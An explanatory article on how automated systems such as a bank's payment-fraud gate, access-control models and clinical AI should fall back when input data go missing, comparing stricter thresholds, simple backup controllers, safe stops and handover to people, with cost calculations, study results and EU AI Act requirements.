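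The "not a number" value in the standard computer format for decimals is a poor way to mark a missing score, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it comes out false. A program that reviews payments scoring below 0.95 and passes the rest will pass a payment with no score. If the same threshold is written so that the program passes payments scoring at least 0.95 and reviews the rest, it will review that payment.

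An ordinary number can stand in for a missing score, but only if it sends the case to review. In 12,000 test runs for *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state their confidence. Eight runs produced no figure, and the researchers scored them 0 so that they would be reviewed first. A filter where 0 means "harmless" needs a high score instead, as with the empty replies in Leong's tests.

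Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how much protection can be lost when values are missing. They studied programs that decide who may open which records, using a trained model and fixed prohibitions that override it. A prohibition such as "deny access to contractors" has no effect if the field for employment status is blank. When the researchers removed attributes from the requests, the prohibitions failed to apply to 59.8% of the requests they should have stopped. The trained model refused most of these by itself, so only 2.8% of the prohibited requests succeeded, but an attacker who controlled the model could have approved all 59.8%. The researchers wrote the access policy they tested, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real organisations.

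In the payment gate, an invalid state could send all 1,000 hourly payments to review. That would cost 5,000 an hour, less than filling in the typical value, but the reviewers can handle only 400 payments an hour. The queue would grow by 600 payments an hour, so the bank also needs a way to decide some payments without a valid score.

### Stricter thresholds and fewer permitted actions

*Graded restriction* limits what a system may do more tightly as it loses more of its inputs. The simplest version raises the decision threshold, as in Jaeger and colleagues' small test on corrupted images.

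A cautious system can escalate most legitimate requests even when no input is missing. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested a model that escalated every access request on which its confidence was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, the model denied 0.005% of legitimate requests and escalated 75.7%. Over 20 test runs with about 1,092 legitimate requests each, that is roughly one denial and 16,500 escalations. Reporting only the denial rate would make the system look almost perfect.

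At a threshold of 0.7, the model denied 1.6% of legitimate requests and escalated 30.4%. The best choice depends on how heavily an escalation is weighted relative to a wrongful denial. Among systems that wrongly permitted at most 2% of forbidden requests, the 0.95 threshold was best only if an escalation counted less than 0.23% as much as a wrongful denial. Above about 21%, a system that hardly ever escalated was better. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had no data on how long escalations take, so they did not recommend a threshold. The test used the same self-written policy and intact inputs, so it measures the drawbacks of caution but not how well caution protects a damaged system.

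During the outage, limiting which payments the payment gate may pass works better than a stricter threshold. Without the account's age, the correct score is 0.924 for every payment, so any threshold either passes all of them or sends all of them to review. Passing a payment costs 0.076*L* on average, where *L* is the loss if it is fraudulent, and a review costs 5, so passing is cheaper when *L* is below about 66. With that limit, the gate passes the 600 small payments and sends the 400 large ones to review, which the staff can just manage. The cost is 1,824 for missed frauds and 2,000 for reviews, or 3,824 an hour.

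The limit should depend on why the data are missing. If the field disappeared only for accounts with bad values, payments without it would have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and the limit would fall to about 17. A bank that doesn't know the reason can start with the lower limit and raise it once audits show that the field disappears randomly.

### A simple controller that takes over

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety, and switches to it before that becomes impossible.

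For example, a robot moving towards a wall at 10 metres a second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the robot travels another metre between checks. The module must therefore brake when the distance is 11 metres or less. Provided the robot never exceeds that speed, it does not hit the wall, however badly the complex controller steers.

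The guarantee covers a faulty controller but not a faulty sensor. If the distance sensor reads 3 metres too high, the robot may have only 7 metres left when it starts to brake and would hit the wall at about 5.5 metres a second. The decision module therefore needs an information source that does not fail together with the main controller's.

In a payment gate, the simple controller might pass payments to anyone the customer has paid before and send the rest to review. Suppose the list of past payees is in a separate database that the gate's model does not use, and 600 of the 1,000 payments qualify, with the usual mix of amounts and a fraud rate of 2%. The rule passes 12 frauds, which cost 1,200, and sends 400 payments to review, which costs 2,000. The total of 3,200 an hour is less than the cost of the limit on amounts. But the 2% comes from past payments, and no physical law keeps it constant,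 so engineers can verify that the program follows the rule but not that the rule is safe.

In the access-control study, a list of fixed prohibitions works like a simple controller with the final say. The researchers tested it on two policies based on real organisations, first using a list they had checked against the complete policy. The trained models alone would have granted 41% and 21% of the prohibited requests. The list blocked all of those requests without blocking any legitimate ones.

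They then used a list that one of them had written from the policy's text and nobody had checked. It blocked 54% of legitimate access under the first policy and 58% under the second. Under the first policy it also reduced wrongful permissions to 8%, so the faulty list would have looked better in a test that counted only wrongful permissions. Most mistakes came from sentences such as "only members of this department may view invoices", which hold within one part of an organisation while rules elsewhere give other people access. Lists written by three language models contained many of the same mistakes. A simple controller's rules therefore need to be checked as well as its code.

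### A safe stop

A system can also stop acting until its inputs return. Stopping one function is sometimes enough, as with the repaired MCAS on the 737 MAX.

For the payment gate, a stop means refusing every payment. If refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 10 in lost business and complaints, refusing 924 of them costs 9,240 an hour, more than the 7,600 it would cost to pass everything. In general, refusing is cheaper than passing when

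*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *r*, that is, when *p* > *r*/(*L* + *r*),

where *p* is the probability of fraud and *r* the cost of refusing a legitimate payment. With *L* = 100 and *r* = 10, the dividing line is 9.1%. The outage leaves the fraud rate at 7.6%, just below it.

The safest way to stop depends on the situation, and a system that misjudges the situation can choose the wrong one. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over. The taxi dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions had the opposite problem, because they blocked the fire engines by standing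 still.

An engineer can check in advance that a brake works or that a gate blocks payments on command, but it is much harder to test whether the system will choose the right way to stop in an emergency it has misinterpreted.

### Handover to a person

A person can take over if they have information that the system lacks. Reviewers who see the same blank field as the system may be worse than no reviewers. If they miss half the frauds, a review during the outage costs 8.8 (5 for the work and 3.8 for missed frauds), while passing the payment without review costs 7.6.

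Calling the customer provides independent evidence. If a call costs 7 and settles the question, it is slightly cheaper than passing an average payment. It saves much more on a large payment, which costs 14.4 to pass and 12.2 to send to a review that misses half the frauds. With calls and the limit on amounts, the total cost is 4,624 an hour, compared with 6,712 with the reviewers who lack the field.

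In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether 259 clinicians from nine US states decided as well after a machine handed a case over to them as they would have without the machine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. A model gave a separate prediction for each of the three conditions.

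Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction that was likely to be wrong. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other 134, a message that the model deferred to them replaced the suspect ones. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that the message said nothing about whether the patient had the condition. For the conditions with suspect predictions, the results were:

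| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians missed about as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong advice. In both cases, they missed significantly more than clinicians without AI. The pattern for diagnoses was similar. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions.

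Whether hiding the predictions is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed treatment is compared with a needless one. For 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that do not, showing the predictions leads to 41 missed and 55 needless treatments, while hiding them leads to 42 missed and 41 needless treatments. Hiding is better unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as harmful as a needless one. The difference of one missed treatment could easily be due to chance, so the exact ratio means little. The overall gain of five points is also uncertain, because the researchers tested each group for significance only against decisions made without AI.

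The abstention rule in this experiment was close to ideal. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and included a few correct ones to make the rule more realistic. The 28 predictions they could hide were right 10% of the time on average, while the other 107 were right 91% of the time. A rule based on confidence scores would leave more wrong predictions visible and hide more right ones, especially if damaged inputs made the scores too high.

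The study was also an online survey, which put clinicians under less pressure than they would face on a hospital ward. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both groups. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, hiding the predictions raised missed treatments by only 2 points, compared with 13 points among the others. This suggests training could help, but the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

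### Measuring what happens to escalated cases

Many evaluations of escalation count only the errors among cases that the system decides alone. READY, a method from the company Scale AI, judges the combined result of the system and its reviewers. If the system decides a share *c* of cases and is right on a share *a* of those, and reviewers are right on a share *h* of the rest, the overall reliability is

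*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems that answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan. They used half the cases to find the confidence threshold that met a reliability target with the fewest reviews. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability reached the target.

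Two models with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. Working alone on the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases sent to review, but it did not qualify because its lower estimate was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to a person.

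The main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers were right 90% of the time instead of measuring their accuracy. This assumption also meant that no system in the test could exceed 90%. They calculated that reviewers would have to be right at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5's result to stand, and at least 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would still qualify.

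In the clinician experiment, people were right on only 55% of the decisions that the model handed over. Those were unusually difficult cases in a different task, so 55% can't simply replace the assumed 90%, but it shows that the assumption needs testing. Reviewers may also become less accurate as they receive more cases, which a fixed *h* doesn't account for.

Chatrath and colleagues tested these systems on intact patient records, so their results do not show how reliable any of them would be after losing a data source. Their own rules require a new test after a material change in a system's tools or cases. The payment gate would therefore need separate tests for its normal mode and each fallback. The outage can simultaneously reduce the number of payments the gate decides, increase its errors on those payments, and leave reviewers with less information.

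### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Those people must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards bodies were still working out how to test compliance.

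The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to alter their outputs or performance. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not require any particular fallback or set a maximum error rate for a system running on its backup.

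These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review also lists credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. The payment gate would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring.

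### Can attackers use a fallback to stop a service?

If a bank refuses payments whenever a data source is missing, anyone who can cut off that source can shut down its payment service. The access-control study shows that the danger is real. Corrupted attributes that triggered false prohibitions made the program block 44.2% of the requests that the list should have left alone, but it granted none of the prohibited requests.

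Continuing as usual also lets a thief who can cut off the source submit payments that the gate would normally have caught. The table compares the hourly cost of an ordinary outage with that of an outage in which thieves add 100 fraudulent payments and choose the largest amounts that each fallback will pass. It assumes that there are enough reviewers, that they make no mistakes, and that the thieves cannot use a payee the customer has paid before.

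| Response to the lost source | Reviews in an ordinary outage | Cost of an ordinary outage | Cost with 100 added frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the typical value | 0 | 7,600 | 26,600 |
| Send everything to review | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Limit the amount | 400 | 3,824 | 7,824 |
| Pass only known payees | 400 | 3,200 | 3,700 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,240 | 9,240 |

In an ordinary outage, a complete stop is the most expensive response. An hour of it costs 6,640 more than a normal hour, compared with 1,224 more for a limit on amounts. Filling in the typical value becomes more expensive than stopping at nine added frauds an hour, while a limit on amounts does so only at 136. A partial fallback therefore reduces both what an attacker can steal and the harm they can do by disrupting the service.

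These results depend on the cost of refusing a legitimate payment. If that cost were below about 3.5 instead of 10, stopping would be the cheapest response even to an ordinary outage. In other systems, one option can be clearly better. A factory robot can usually stop at little risk, while an aircraft in flight has to keep some form of control.

Limiting a fallback to the affected cases also reduces the damage. If account ages are missing only for payments through one card reader company, the gate can restrict those payments and treat the others as usual. If the gate returns to normal only after the source has worked for ten minutes without interruption, an attacker can keep the fallback running indefinitely by interrupting the source for a few seconds every nine minutes. A bank should therefore choose a fallback that it could tolerate for days, and let staff end it early once they have confirmed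 from another source that the data are correct.
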